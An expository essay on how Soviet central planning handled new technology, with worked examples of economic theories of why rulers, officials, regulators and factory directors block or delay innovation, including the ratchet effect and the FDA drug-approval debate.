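# Central planning and the incentives of state officials to block or delay new technology

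## How a planned economy decided on new technology

Under central planning, state bodies decide what firms produce and what inputs and equipment they use. The Soviet Union ran most of its economy this way from the late 1920s until shortly before its collapse in 1991, and the communist governments of Eastern Europe adopted the system after the Second World War. Before a factory could get a better machine, officials had to put the machine in a plan, find money for it and order another factory to build it. Some of those officials stood to lose from the change. Officials in market economies hold similar power where the government runs the telephones or the banks, or decides who may operate driverless taxis.

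Economists divide the life of a technology into stages. An invention is a new device or method shown to work. Innovation is its first practical use in production or sale, and diffusion is its spread from the first users to the rest of an industry or country. A country can be good at one of these and poor at the others. In *Science Policy in the Soviet Union*, a study for the US National Science Foundation, Cocks (1980) writes that Russian science had always been strong in theory and ahead of Russian technology, but had persistent trouble getting results into factories.

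### The chain of command

The Communist Party's Politburo, a small committee of the country's leaders, set priorities for the economy and science. The Party's Secretariat made day-to-day decisions and could intervene in the work of any ministry to enforce those priorities. The Council of Ministers, the government proper, turned the Politburo's priorities into decrees and approved the national plan.

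State committees sat beneath the Council, each with one function for the whole economy. Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, drew up the annual and five-year plans. The State Committee for Science and Technology oversaw research and helped choose which new technologies went into those plans. Gossnab handled the supply of materials and equipment. Other committees dealt with technical standards and with inventions. The State Bank had the same rank as the committees.

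A ministry ran one branch of industry, such as coal or chemicals. Its enterprises were state-owned factories or firms, each with a director who answered to the ministry. The ministry set their plan targets, the output or other figures that each enterprise had to reach in a given period. Most industrial research was done in institutes that belonged to the ministry but were separate from its factories. Soviet leaders had chosen this separation early and deliberately. Cocks writes that they believed one large institute serving a whole branch would do better than the scattered laboratories of capitalist firms, which competed and kept secrets from each other.

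Cocks describes the structure in the 1970s and warns against the Western view that it was tightly coordinated. In 1972 nearly 140 ministries at various levels had their own research establishments. The first annual plan for introducing new technology dates from 1949, two decades after the first five-year plan, and until 1962 the science plans had no sections on the financing of research or on its materials and equipment.

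### One machine's route through the system

In this hypothetical example from the early 1970s, engineers at an institute under the machine-tool ministry propose an automatic lathe. The factories with the most use for it make tractors and belong to a different ministry. The steps in the example follow Cocks and Schroeder (1989), in *The Implementation and Integration of Innovations in Soviet-Type Economies*.

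The institute first had to get its project into a research plan. Its own ministry could approve an ordinary project. A project of national importance had to join the list of about 250 priority problems that the five-year plan had included since 1966, so the institute also had to persuade Gosplan and the State Committee for Science and Technology. Projects in a plan received funding. The institute usually charged only the cost of labour and materials, so it gained nothing by working more cheaply.

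The engineers then designed the lathe, usually without a workshop to test it in. They usually had little or no contact with the people who would build it, because the ministry typically picked the producing enterprise only once the project was complete. That enterprise now had a new item in its plan and needed investment funds to retool, and getting them depended mostly on decisions higher up. It also needed materials, perhaps of a better grade than its routine allotment, and perhaps from a supplier under a third ministry with its own targets. Meanwhile officials had to set the lathe's price, either as cost plus a fixed margin or from an estimate of its "useful effect".

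The tractor factories came last. Their ministry had to include the lathe in its own investment plan, and Schroeder reports that both technology and information about it spread slowly between ministries. A tractor director who did receive the lathe had to stop a production line to install it, but still had to meet the same target for tractors.

An idea that began on the factory floor needed approval from above. If an enterprise's own laboratory developed a patentable product, the director had to wait for clearance from the bureaucracy before making it. The inventor received a lump sum, capped at a low level, and the patent gave no exclusive right to use the invention. Half a dozen bodies could stall a new product by doing nothing, and hardly anyone below the Politburo could push it through alone. Schroeder puts typical Soviet lead times at more than double those in the West.

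How much the factory at the end of this chain could gain depended partly on its wage fund, the total it could pay in wages. The fund normally rose and fell with the number of workers. A factory with 1,000 workers might have a fund of 150,000 roubles a month. If the new lathes let it do without 50 workers, the fund would normally shrink by about 7,500 roubles. The director would then have fewer workers for the next emergency and no spare money to share among those who stayed.

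High costs did not threaten the factory's survival either. Economists call the expectation that the state will cover an enterprise's losses a soft budget constraint. Soviet law allowed for bankruptcy, but according to Schroeder it was not a real threat, because banks and officials covered the bills or cancelled the debts of enterprises that lost money for years. Directors still had a reason to avoid new technology, even though a failed experiment would not ruin the enterprise. Their bonuses depended on meeting the output target, and a botched installation could make them miss it.

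### Forbidden, delayed or unwanted

A country's factories can lack a technology because officials forbade it, because they took years to approve and supply it, or because nobody in a position to use it had a reason to ask for it. The result looks much the same from outside, and people who write about Soviet backwardness often don't distinguish between these causes.

Under Stalin, the authorities forced their own interpretations of theory on scientists and deliberately suppressed or held back fields such as biology and cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Officials can also block a technology without a decree, using their power to stop something that people would otherwise adopt. Schroeder describes planning agencies that tended to suppress major innovations from below because these might upset the plan.

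In cases of delay, the state wanted a machine but still waited years for it to work. *Longer Leadtimes*, a CIA paper on how the Soviet Union used Western technology, found that defence and energy projects usually got special handling and put their imports to work promptly, while the process dragged in most other sectors. Among other causes, the paper cited the lack of a single body to coordinate purchase and installation, and official reluctance to let production managers meet foreign suppliers, which often led to equipment being installed wrongly. Since the favoured sectors managed well enough under the same government, the delays elsewhere were at least partly due to low priority and poor coordination. It can still be hard to tell delay from blocking, because an official who dislikes a machine can leave the paperwork untouched, and the dates in the file will look the same as if the official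 had been busy.

If enterprises did not want a new technology, there may be no file on it. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained in 1971 that enterprises shied away from innovation as the devil shies away from incense. One reason was the ratchet effect, by which good performance this year raised next year's target. Lifting a ban would have made no difference to a director in that position, and quicker paperwork would have made little. Schroeder thinks the behaviour of enterprises was probably the most serious drag on innovation in the system.

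### What Marx and Lange expected

Socialist thinkers had expected planning to speed technical progress. Marx's argument, in *Capital Volume One* (1867), starts from the price of labour. A machine saves society labour whenever making it takes less labour than it displaces. A factory owner, however, gains only if the machine costs less than the wages it saves, and in Marx's theory wages cover only part of the work that people do. Marx imagined a machine that cost £3,000, the same as the yearly wages of the 150 men it displaced. If the men worked half of each day for their wages and half for the owner's profit, a ratio Marx used in a neighbouring example, their year's labour was worth £6,000. To extend the example, a machine costing £4,000 would save a good deal of labour, but no owner would buy it.

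Marx gave the real example of an American stone-breaking machine that the English did not use because English stone-breakers earned so little. He concluded in a footnote that a communistic society would have "a very different scope for the employment of machinery".

Oskar Lange, a Polish economist who taught in Chicago, argued, in Schroeder's summary, that a capitalist firm has a motive to hold back an innovation that would destroy the value of plant it already owns, and that a socialist firm would not. The argument is strongest under monopoly, since otherwise a competitor will introduce the new process anyway. Lange thought monopoly had become normal under capitalism. In *The Way to the Socialist Planned Economy*, Breit and Lange (1934) argued that cartels and expensive single-purpose plant had made the capitalist economy rigid, and that only a socialist plan could now coordinate production.

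The argument about old equipment is weak because it assumes that only owners will defend what they have. A director with a target to meet may be just as reluctant to replace a production line that works. Ludwig von Mises, an Austrian critic of socialism, had predicted around 1920 that socialist firms would avoid risk.

The Soviet record is not a clean test of Lange's model, because he defended market socialism, which the Soviet Union did not practise. Kowalik (1987), in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society*, records that in 1943 Lange described the Soviet economy as a war economy, subordinate to rapid industrialisation and preparation for war. Two years later Lange gave up on a second edition of the 1938 book that had made the case for socialism, because it was by then too far from his views. The Soviet record bears more directly on the claim by Soviet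 spokesmen that central planning would avoid duplicated research, spread information freely and put resources behind the best technology.

### The record to be explained

The Soviet Union spent heavily on science. By Cocks's figures, official spending rose from 1.3 percent of national income in 1950 to 4.8 percent in 1975, while American research spending peaked at 2.5 percent of gross national product (GNP, a country's total output) in 1965. The two percentages use different measures of income, so the true gap is uncertain. A CIA memorandum called it a paradox that the Soviet Union made massive and continuing investments yet lagged behind the West in nearly every area of science and technology, though by less in the military sector.

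In *Innovation and Dynamism* (2010), the Hungarian economist János Kornai lists 87 major civilian innovations since the Russian Revolution of 1917. Capitalist countries introduced all of them first.

Kornai looked for revolutionary new civilian products that changed daily life, such as the computer, the mobile phone and the internet. This leaves out weapons, a field in which Kornai grants that socialist countries did develop new products. It also gives little weight to new ways of making old products, such as the steelmaking methods in which Soviet industry was once an early leader, and to the small improvements that account for much of the growth in productivity. A list of firsts also favours rich countries, and many capitalist countries would score badly on it. Still, the score is 87 to nothing, so disputes over which items belong on the list matter little.

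A country that quickly follows the leader in a new technology can do nearly as well as the leader. Kornai's table of plastics shows that the Soviet Union generally began production well after the leading countries. It was early in one case, which makes it hard to attribute the other lags to a general inability to master the chemistry. Schroeder cites a wider study from the University of Birmingham, in England, which examined eight key technologies and found no substantial narrowing of the overall gap with the West. The gap had clearly widened in computers, electronics and advanced chemicals.

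Schroeder's broadest measure is GNP per employed worker. In 1960 the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe produced about 56 percent as much per worker as the major members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies. In 1987 they produced about half as much. The figures rest on CIA estimates, and Schroeder offers them as a rough gauge of technology, since output per worker also depends on factors such as the amount of equipment and the quality of farmland. Over those 27 years, output per worker grew only about 0.4 percentage points a year more slowly than in the West. That shortfall would be unremarkable between two rich countries, but the planned economies had started far behind and had foreign technology to copy, and Schroeder argues that they should have been closing the gap steadily. The gap narrowed somewhat in the early years, then widened in the 1970s and 1980s.

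## Theories of why officials resist new technology

Officials in the Soviet bloc may have held back better machines on purpose, or they may have tried to pick good projects and picked badly. Either could produce a gap in output per worker. Economists have several theories of official resistance, most of them developed for other settings, such as nineteenth-century monarchies, state coal mines in democracies and the American drug regulator. The theories differ on what officials want and therefore on which technologies they will resist, so cases can help to decide between them.

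### Rulers who fear losing power

One theory of political resistance borrows from the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 observation that a monopolist has less to gain from a new product than an outsider has, which economists call the replacement effect. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year from an old product and could earn 120 from a better one. The monopolist would gain only 20 by switching, because the new sales would replace the old ones, while a newcomer would gain the full 120. If the new product costs 50 a year to develop, only the newcomer would profit from developing it.

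A new technology may raise a country's output and its rulers' tax revenue, but rulers may still block it if they fear it will make them more likely to lose power. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) call this fear the political replacement effect.

Acemoglu and Robinson suggest three ways in which a new technology could weaken a ruler's hold on power. First, it may enrich a rival group, as industry enriched factory owners in the nineteenth century, and the group can use the money to compete for power. Second, a ruler who governs by force knows which regions are restless and posts troops there, but after an economic upheaval a revolt could start anywhere, so the same army has to cover more ground. Third, a ruler who has survived for years is probably well suited to present conditions, and loses that advantage when conditions change.

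In the model, output per person is A. The ruler can adopt a technology that raises it to αA, where α is greater than 1, and adoption costs nothing. Citizens then learn how much it would cost them to replace the ruler and decide whether to do so. This cost is partly random, and it can be negative if the ruler is bad enough. As a share of output, it averages μ if the ruler has adopted the technology and γμ if the ruler has refused, so a higher μ means the ruler is harder to remove. γ is at least 1 and measures how much adoption weakens the ruler's protection against being replaced. If γ = 2, adoption halves that average.

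Citizens know that any successor would adopt the technology. They replace a ruler who has refused it whenever the cost of doing so is less than the gain, α − 1. They replace a ruler who has adopted it only if the cost turns out to be negative. If the cost is equally likely to fall anywhere within half a unit of its average, the ruler's chance of survival is

- ½ + μ after adopting the technology, and
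- ½ + γμ − (α − 1) after refusing it,

with both figures limited to the range from 0 to 1. The ruler adopts if α times the first chance is at least as large as the second.

Suppose the technology raises output by 5 percent (α = 1.05) and γ is 2. A ruler with almost no protection (μ = 0.02) adopts it, because the chance of survival is 52 percent after adopting and 49 percent after refusing. At μ = 0.5, the ruler is safe either way and adopts for the extra revenue. At μ = 0.2, the chance of survival is 70 percent after adopting and 85 percent after refusing. The 5 percent gain in revenue does not make up for the lower chance of survival, so the ruler blocks the technology, as does any ruler with μ between about 0.08 and 0.45. Blocking is therefore most likely among rulers who have considerable protection but could still lose power.

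A simplified example, cruder than the model, brings out how heavily the future weighs in the decision. Suppose a ruler collects the same rent (income from holding power) every year until someone removes the ruler, and has the same chance of surviving each year. Let β be the weight that the ruler gives to next year's income compared with this year's. The value of holding power is then

rent / (1 − β × chance of survival).

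With β = 0.95, and a technology that raises the yearly rent from 10 to 12, three rulers would reason as follows.

| Ruler | Choice | Yearly rent | Chance of survival | Value of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly safe, but threatened by change | Refuse | 10 | 0.90 | 69 |
| | Adopt | 12 | 0.70 | 36 |
| Very secure | Refuse | 10 | 0.99 | 168 |
| | Adopt | 12 | 0.98 | 174 |
| Facing strong competition | Refuse | 10 | 0.40 | 16 |
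| | Adopt | 12 | 0.50 | 23 |

The first ruler turns down a 20% rise in income and would turn down any rent below about 23. The second ruler, who is very secure, adopts the new technology by a narrow margin. The third adopts it because refusing is more dangerous.

In the full model, a planner who cared only about output would always adopt the technology. Society would benefit from higher output and from being able to remove bad rulers more easily, but the ruler fears the second benefit.

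In an earlier version of the same paper, Acemoglu and Robinson (2002) also predicted that rulers are more likely to block new technology when they draw large rents from sources that don't grow with it, such as the labour of serfs. Rulers are less likely to block it when the workforce is well educated, since the gains from industry are then larger. A foreign threat also makes blocking less likely, because a backward country is easier to invade and a ruler who loses a war may lose everything.

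Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) take their evidence in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* from the nineteenth century. They report that in 1850 Britain had 9,797 kilometres of railway and Germany 5,856, while the Habsburg empire had 1,357 and the Russian empire, by far the largest of the four, had 501. They argue that landowners in Britain and Germany felt secure enough to let industry grow, while the Russian and Habsburg elites feared revolution and held it back. The tsars changed course after losing the Crimean War in 1856, which fits their prediction that foreign threats make elites less likely to block development.

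The theory fits the history well, but nobody measured μ or γ in 1850, so a historian who already knows which elites survived can easily call them secure. Germany is a difficult case for the theory. Acemoglu and Robinson note that it experienced the revolutions of 1848 as intensely as Austria-Hungary did. They date the German landowners' security to the second half of the century, which is also when German industry began to grow rapidly. In the 2000 paper, they call their account of the causes speculative.

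The Soviet leadership faced no competitive elections and had powerful foreign enemies. On this theory, it should have welcomed new technology, especially in weapons, and blocked only what loosened its hold on the country, such as machines that let people copy and exchange information freely. If Soviet leaders blocked a technology that posed no such danger, the theory does not explain why. It also explains little about the behavior of factory directors or middle-ranking officials, who do not rule the country and so cannot lose control of it. The theory can be extended to a ministry that would lose authority to another ministry, since the same calculation applies.

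### Groups with income at stake

An older theory is that people who would earn less under a new technology use whatever influence they have to keep the old one, even when the new one doesn't threaten anyone's rule. Simon Kuznets discussed the idea in 1968, and Mancur Olson and Joel Mokyr developed it in books of 1982 and 1990. Per Krusell and José-Víctor Ríos-Rull gave it mathematical form in "Vested Interests in a Theory of Growth and Stagnation" (1996), and Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott did so in "Monopoly Rights: A Barrier to Riches" (1997).

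People who lose from a new technology can block it politically even when they lose less than others gain. Suppose a new loom costs 1,000 weavers £50 a year each and saves a million buyers of cloth 10 pence each. Together the buyers gain £100,000 and the weavers lose £50,000. But a weaver will go to a meeting over £50, and no buyer will go to one over 10 pence. Olson argued in the 1960s that the general public is too large and scattered to organise in its own defence.

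The economist Gordon Tullock explained why the people who lose from a new technology can resist it so stubbornly. *Rents and Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2019) summarises his argument that the value of a privilege tends to go to its first holders. Suppose the state limits the number of licences in some trade, and each licence brings in an extra £5,000 a year. The first holder can sell it for perhaps £100,000. A reformer will therefore find that the current holders have mostly paid full price for their licences and earn only an ordinary return on that money. They would lose all of it if a new technology made the licences worthless.

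Acemoglu and Robinson object to the whole approach because a group strong enough to block a technology should also be strong enough to allow it and tax the proceeds. If the technology makes the country richer, the gains can compensate the losers and still leave everyone else better off.

Their model has a monopolist who also controls the government. The monopolist can pay a cost C to keep out a rival with a better technology, and so protect a profit Π. Letting the rival in means giving up that profit, but a monopolist who stays in power can tax the rival and collect G. Power also brings in other taxes, worth T. The chance of keeping power is q after blocking and s after letting the rival in, and s is no higher than q. Blocking pays if

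(q − s)T + Π − sG > C.

Suppose T is 100, Π is 20, G is 30 and C is 5. If the monopolist is sure to stay in power either way, the left side is −10 and the rival enters the market. If the chance of keeping power is 0.9 after blocking and 0.6 without blocking, the left side is 32 and the monopolist blocks. The rival's product does the same economic damage in both cases, so the different outcome is due to the political risk alone.

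However, the result depends on G being larger than Π, which is true in the model only if the new technology is much better than the old. If G were 10, a perfectly secure monopolist would gain 10 by blocking, at a cost of 5, and would do it. Many innovations are small improvements, and in Acemoglu and Robinson's own model, people may block these out of economic self-interest alone.

Acemoglu and Robinson's historical evidence is also mixed. The Luddites, skilled weavers who lost their work to machines, failed to stop mechanisation, which suggests that economic losers without power achieve little. British landowners had power but did not use it against industry, although the repeal of the Corn Laws (tariffs on imported grain) in 1846 went against their interests and their rents fell from the 1870s. Yet Acemoglu and Robinson concede that British land rents rose during the first half of the nineteenth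 century, when landowners would have had the best chance of stopping industry, so for most of that time landowners had little to be compensated for.

Defenders of the older theory can also reply that promises of compensation are hard to enforce. Suppose a ministry offers to pay 500 clerks for life if they accept a machine that does their work. The clerks' only way to enforce the promise is to disrupt the office, which they can't do once the machine is running, and a later minister may cut the payments. Sensible clerks will therefore refuse the machine even if the offer is generous and sincere. An official whose department would close is in an even weaker position, since the law seldom allows anyone to pay officials for giving up their posts.

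Acemoglu and Robinson make the same argument about rulers, whom nobody can credibly promise to compensate after they lose power. The two theories become similar when this argument is applied to clerks. The clerks would lose income, but they refuse because they would also lose the power to demand payment. In a chapter for the *Handbook of Economic Growth*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005) treat political losers and economic losers as separate sources of inefficiency.

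The theories still have different implications in practice. If people oppose a technology because it threatens their income, a credible guarantee against that loss should end most of the opposition. The guarantee could be a signed agreement that nobody will lose a job or take a pay cut, or, better still, a payment in advance. If opposition continues after such a guarantee, either the opponents don't believe it or they are defending something other than income.

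### Politicians who want jobs

*Politicians and Firms*, a 1994 working paper by Shleifer and Vishny, starts from state ownership, which plays no special part in the two theories above. They observe that publicly owned firms around the world employ too many people. City governments in the United States typically used 20 to 30 percent more workers than private contractors for the same output. In Greece, the entire staff of a public enterprise could change when the opposition won an election.

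One common explanation for waste in state firms is that well-meaning ministers do not know what goes on inside them. Shleifer and Vishny find this plausible for research projects, where costs are uncertain, but not for coal mines. They write that everyone in Britain knew which mines were inefficient, and that the Labour Party kept them open largely to hold the support of unionised workers. Their theory assumes that politicians know about the waste and benefit from it.

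In the model, a firm employs L more workers than it needs and pays each of them a wage w. The politician gets a benefit B(L) from these jobs. The benefit may be votes or union support, but it may also be that the workers don't riot, so the theory can apply without elections. The politician can obtain a subsidy T for the firm from the treasury, at a political cost C(T). This cost is generally smaller than T, because the money belongs to the public.

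If the politician controls hiring and bribes are impossible, the politician spends all the firm's profits on extra workers. The politician adds jobs until the political benefit of one more job equals the political damage from the subsidy that pays for it. Suppose the wage is £10,000 and the politician minds spending £1 of public money as much as 30 pence of private money. The politician will then keep any job worth more than £3,000 to him or her, even if the worker produces nothing.

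Selling a state firm may not reduce its surplus employment. Politicians can control a private firm through regulation, and Shleifer and Vishny show that such a firm may carry more surplus workers than a state-owned one, because the politician can make shareholders pay for the extra jobs instead of having to find subsidies for them. If bribery had no limits, ownership and control would not affect staffing, because the manager and politician would always strike whatever bargain suited them both. In practice, a politician who has taken money to permit dismissals can demand the jobs again, and no court will enforce the original deal.

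This basic model contains no choice of technology, but one is easy to add. Suppose a machine costs £600,000 a year and does the work of 100 people who earn £10,000 each. A manager who can dismiss them saves £400,000 a year by using the machine. If the politician insists that all 100 stay, the firm still pays their wages, so the machine leaves it £600,000 a year worse off. The manager will therefore not ask for the machine, so the politician never has to refuse it.

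On this reasoning, officials should resist labour-saving machines but not those that improve quality or add a new product. They may even push an advanced technology that the market does not want. Shleifer and Vishny cite the supersonic airliner Concorde, which French politicians chose over a jet with wider commercial appeal. Resistance should also be weaker where dismissed workers can easily find other jobs, since they would be less grateful to officials for saving their old ones. If officials resisted labour-saving and other technologies equally, concern for jobs would not explain much of their resistance.

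Incentive pay for managers does not solve the problem, because politicians can cancel it. According to Shleifer and Vishny, governments in French-speaking Africa often cancelled incentive contracts once managers began to lay off workers.

### Committees that cannot stop a bad project

Under a soft budget constraint, the state keeps paying for projects that fail. Qian and Xu (1998) argue in *Innovation and Bureaucracy under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints* that this leads officials to reject some good projects before they begin. The officials want good projects to succeed, but they know they will be unable to stop the bad ones later.

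*Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) sets out the model in stages. At the start, nobody knows whether a project will be cheap or expensive to finish. As an illustration, suppose research costs 10. By the end of it, the inventor knows which kind of project it is, but the funder does not. Development then costs 30. A cheap project is now complete and worth 60 on average, for a profit of 20. An expensive project is unfinished and needs another 40.

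The expensive project costs 80 in total and yields 60, so it should never have started. But by this point the first 40 has been spent, and spending another 40 will yield 60, so a state that controls all the money will pay. The inventor foresees this and benefits personally from finishing, and so has no reason to admit after the research stage that the project is expensive.

An inventor who depends on private investors cannot count on getting the extra 40. The first investor may not have it, or may not want to put so much into one project. A second investor would want a share of the proceeds, so the first would have less reason to supervise the work closely, and a poorly supervised project may no longer be worth finishing. Inventors with expensive projects therefore give up after the research stage, and the investor loses only 10.

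The state's remedy is to screen projects in advance through expert consultations and committee meetings, which take time and produce mistakes. Suppose that half of all proposals are expensive and that screening costs 1 per proposal, including the cost of delay. The table gives the average profit per proposal when each kind of funder screens only if doing so raises its profit.

| How often the committee judges correctly | Single state funder | Many private investors | Gap |
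|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 7 (screens) | 7.5 (screen) | 0.5 |
| 70 percent | 3 (screens) | 5 (do not screen) | 2 |
| 50 percent | 0 (does not screen) | 5 (do not screen) | 5 |

When the committee is right 70 percent of the time, the state turns away three in ten good projects. The state should still use the committee, because it cannot stop bad projects once they start and would make nothing without screening. Private investors are better off letting every project start and losing a little on those that turn out badly.

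Qian and Xu conclude that central funding should do the most harm, compared with a market, in fields where the funding committee knows little beforehand and where the research stage is cheap enough for a market to try many ideas. They add that a central bureaucracy may run fewer projects in parallel, which matters most when nobody can tell which approach will work. In their view, this is why planned economies did so badly in computers but not in nuclear power or aerospace. Maskin and Xu explain that the physics of flight and rockets was well understood from the outset, while the science behind computers was still at an early stage.

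The comparison is suggestive but a weak test. Soviet strength in rockets and weakness in computers were well known before anyone built the model. Xu is also an author of both papers, so the survey is not an independent check. Aerospace and nuclear technology also had military backing and the special handling that defence projects received. A civilian industry with well-understood science would make a better test, since success there would support the theory, and ignorance in committees could not be the main reason for failure.

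This model complements the previous one. Maskin and Xu point out that a government that values employment as well as profit will be even more willing to finish a bad project. It will then have more reason to screen projects and will reject more good ideas, even if no official wants to block them.

### Regulators and the harm nobody sees

A regulator deciding whether to approve a new technology can make two kinds of mistake. Approving a dangerous one harms people, and their families know whom to blame. Rejecting or delaying a useful one also harms people, but most of them will never know that it could have helped them. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore be too cautious.

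An official might have to decide on a drug with a nine in ten chance of saving 500 people a year and a one in ten chance of killing 1,000 before anyone notices the danger. A two-year trial would show whether the drug is safe. Waiting for the trial would lead to 900 avoidable deaths on average, while approving the drug at once would lead to 100. But an official who waits will probably hear no complaint, while one who approves the drug at once has a one in ten chance of a career-ending scandal.

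Most of the debate about this theory concerns the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Seidman's 1977 article *The Politics of Policy Analysis* traces the debate to the sedative thalidomide, which caused severe deformities in babies in other countries around 1960. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept the drug off the US market on the grounds that its maker had not tested it properly, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. Even so, the manufacturer had sent more than 2.5 million tablets to American doctors as "experimental" supplies, and ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken them.

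Congress responded in 1962 with a law that required companies to prove that a new drug was both safe and effective, and to get permission before testing it on people. The paperwork had already been growing, and it now grew much faster. The drug company Parke-Davis had submitted 27 pages for one product in 1938 and 430 for another in 1958. In 1968 it submitted about 72,000 pages, in 167 volumes, for a single anaesthetic.

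Sam Peltzman, an economist of the Chicago school, published an estimate of the law's costs and benefits in 1973. The law's supporters believed that exaggerated advertising had led doctors to buy useless drugs. Peltzman reasoned that if this were so, demand for a new drug should fall as doctors learned how well it worked. He compared demand soon after a drug's launch with demand four years later, found little difference, and concluded that there had been little waste for the law to prevent.

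By Peltzman's figures, American companies introduced about 42 drugs a year based on new chemical substances between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman estimated that consumers gained roughly $100 million a year by spending less on ineffective drugs, but lost $300–400 million a year from the smaller flow of new drugs and of information about them, and another $50 million from weaker competition. The net loss was $250–350 million a year.

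Seidman describes officials' reception of Peltzman's study and similar ones as "exceedingly chilly". Some of the resistance was political, but the method also has weaknesses. The argument about waste assumes that doctors find out within four years whether a drug works. Seidman notes that a doctor generally learns little from experience without a large controlled experiment. Steady demand could therefore mean that the drugs were good, or that nobody had discovered they were bad. Much of the rest of the study depends on this assumption. Demand for new drugs fell after 1962, which Peltzman counted as a loss to patients who lacked information, but if the earlier demand had rested on false claims, Congress intended the fall.

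Peltzman also tried to weigh an occasional disaster like thalidomide against delays to major cures. Seidman calls this comparison highly speculative, because nobody knows how many disasters the law prevented or which cures it delayed. The economists McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) also commented on the study in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, published in the *Journal of Political Economy*.

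The fall in the number of new drugs might have had other causes, such as a shortage of promising ideas. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, therefore compared the United States with Britain, assuming that the two countries had regulated drugs more similarly before 1962. He found that considerably fewer drugs became available in the United States than in Britain between 1962 and 1971. A worldwide shortage of ideas would not explain that difference. The difference was a loss to the United States only if the missing drugs were good ones.

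Even if Peltzman's figures are right, they measure the harm caused by caution and don't show why officials were cautious. Congress wrote the 1962 law, and an FDA official who applied it faithfully would have caused delays even without fearing blame. Testing the motive requires cases where the victims of delay are as visible as the victims of approval. If fear of blame drives officials, they should move faster in those cases.

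The covid vaccines of 2020 come close to such a case, because newspapers printed the number of deaths every day and everyone knew what the vaccines were for. The FDA sped up its approval, as the theory predicts, and *Peltzman Revisited*, a later economic study, describes the net benefits as unprecedented. But the White House was also pressing hard for a vaccine, and an official who fears the president will hurry for that reason alone.

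## Why Soviet factory managers avoided new machines and products

Fear of blame could make an official cautious, and the director of a Soviet factory could also lose most of a year's bonus by installing a new machine.

The fullest account of how directors made decisions about innovation is Berliner's *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry* (1978). Joseph Berliner, an American, began with the enterprise, whereas Western economists usually began with the planners. He asked how prices, decision rules, incentives and organisation affected what the enterprise did. Kaser (1978), reviewing the book, writes that Berliner read almost everything published in Moscow on the subject in the decade after 1965, but Kaser found no sign of interviews with people who had worked in Soviet factories. The book is therefore better evidence of the rules directors faced, and of Soviet writers' complaints, than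 of how any particular director decided.

### The bonus and the changeover

Officials checked output against the plan target every month, quarter and year. According to Schroeder, who draws on Berliner, the bonus rules penalised a director heavily for falling even slightly short. Reaching the target brought a large reward, and exceeding it added only a little more.

Stopping the line to install a new machine put this bonus at risk, and the machine's design was often faulty. A Soviet study that Cocks cites found that in various branches of machine building, mistakes in research and design had left more than half of the planned tasks for new technology incomplete. When a design was faulty, the factory had to redo the designers' work, got little or no credit for it, and could seldom prove who was at fault.

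Directors also worried about getting materials for new products. They got through ordinary shortages with the help of informal and sometimes illegal ties to suppliers, which their superiors tolerated, but a new product might need materials that none of those suppliers had.

A director who kept the old production line running risked little, because customers took what the allocation system sent them and no domestic or foreign rival could win them away. Directors did not face the competitive threat that Berliner called the "invisible foot."

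### A worked example of the ratchet effect

In an example with invented figures, a director receives a bonus of 30 percent of salary for reaching the target, plus 1 percent of salary for each percent above it, and nothing for falling short. With the old machinery, the factory has a 95 percent chance of reaching 101 percent of the target and a 5 percent chance of missing it. The average bonus is therefore 95 percent of 31 percent, or about 29.5 percent of salary.

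In the year a factory changes over to new machinery, its chance of reaching 101 percent of its target drops to 60 percent, and the average bonus drops to 18.6. From the second year on, the factory makes about 10 percent more. It then has a 95 percent chance of reaching 111 percent of the old target, which would bring a bonus of 41, so the average bonus is about 39.

The director's gain now depends on whether the ministry raises the target. If it raises the target by 10 percent, the factory again exceeds it by about 1 percent. The table shows the average bonus as a percentage of one year's salary.

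| Year | Old machinery | New machinery, target unchanged | New machinery, target raised after one good year | New machinery, target raised at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.5 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| 2 | 29.5 | 39.0 | 39.0 | 29.5 |
| 3, 4 and 5 (each) | 29.5 | 39.0 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| Five-year total | 147.3 | 174.4 | 145.9 | 136.4 |

If the ministry leaves the target unchanged, the director gains about 27 percent of a year's salary over five years. The director would come out ahead even if the changeover were certain to wipe out the first year's bonus. If the ministry raises the target after one good year, the director ends up slightly worse off than with the old machinery. If it raises the target at once, the director never recovers the first year's loss, and should accept the machine only if the changeover is no riskier than an ordinary year.

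The factory's output rises by the same amount in all three cases, so in this example the ratchet effect deters the director more than the risky first year does. This is true only for directors who expect to stay. One who will leave after a year bears the cost of the changeover and gets none of the later bonuses, whatever the ministry does.

Directors could escape the ratchet effect by hiding what their factories were able to do. Schroeder reports that they made improvements of their own, mostly to cope with supply problems, but typically only when they could conceal them from the authorities. The *Liberman Proposal*, the economist Evsei Liberman's 1962 reform plan, assumed that enterprises' own calculations were "far lower than their true potentials".

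The ratchet effect is harder to find in statistics, and the case that it was strong still rests mostly on Soviet complaints about it. David Granick, an American economist who had studied Soviet managers since the 1950s, looked for it in *Economic Innovation and Economic Management* (1978). He reasoned that if ministries that beat their targets were then given much harder ones, they should have done worse the next year. In data from the early 1950s, however, ministries that did well one year tended to do well the next. But the complaints were about individual enterprises, for which he had no figures. A ministry could have raised the targets of its best factories and eased those of its worst without changing its own total.

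### Were bonuses large enough to matter?

Bonuses varied a great deal over time. According to Granick, they made up 4 percent of the earnings of managers and professional staff in heavy industry in 1934, 8.9 percent across all industry in 1964 and about 27.5 percent in 1973. If the rest was basic pay, bonuses equaled about 10 percent of salary in 1964 and 38 percent in 1973. The example above therefore fits the 1970s much better than the early 1960s.

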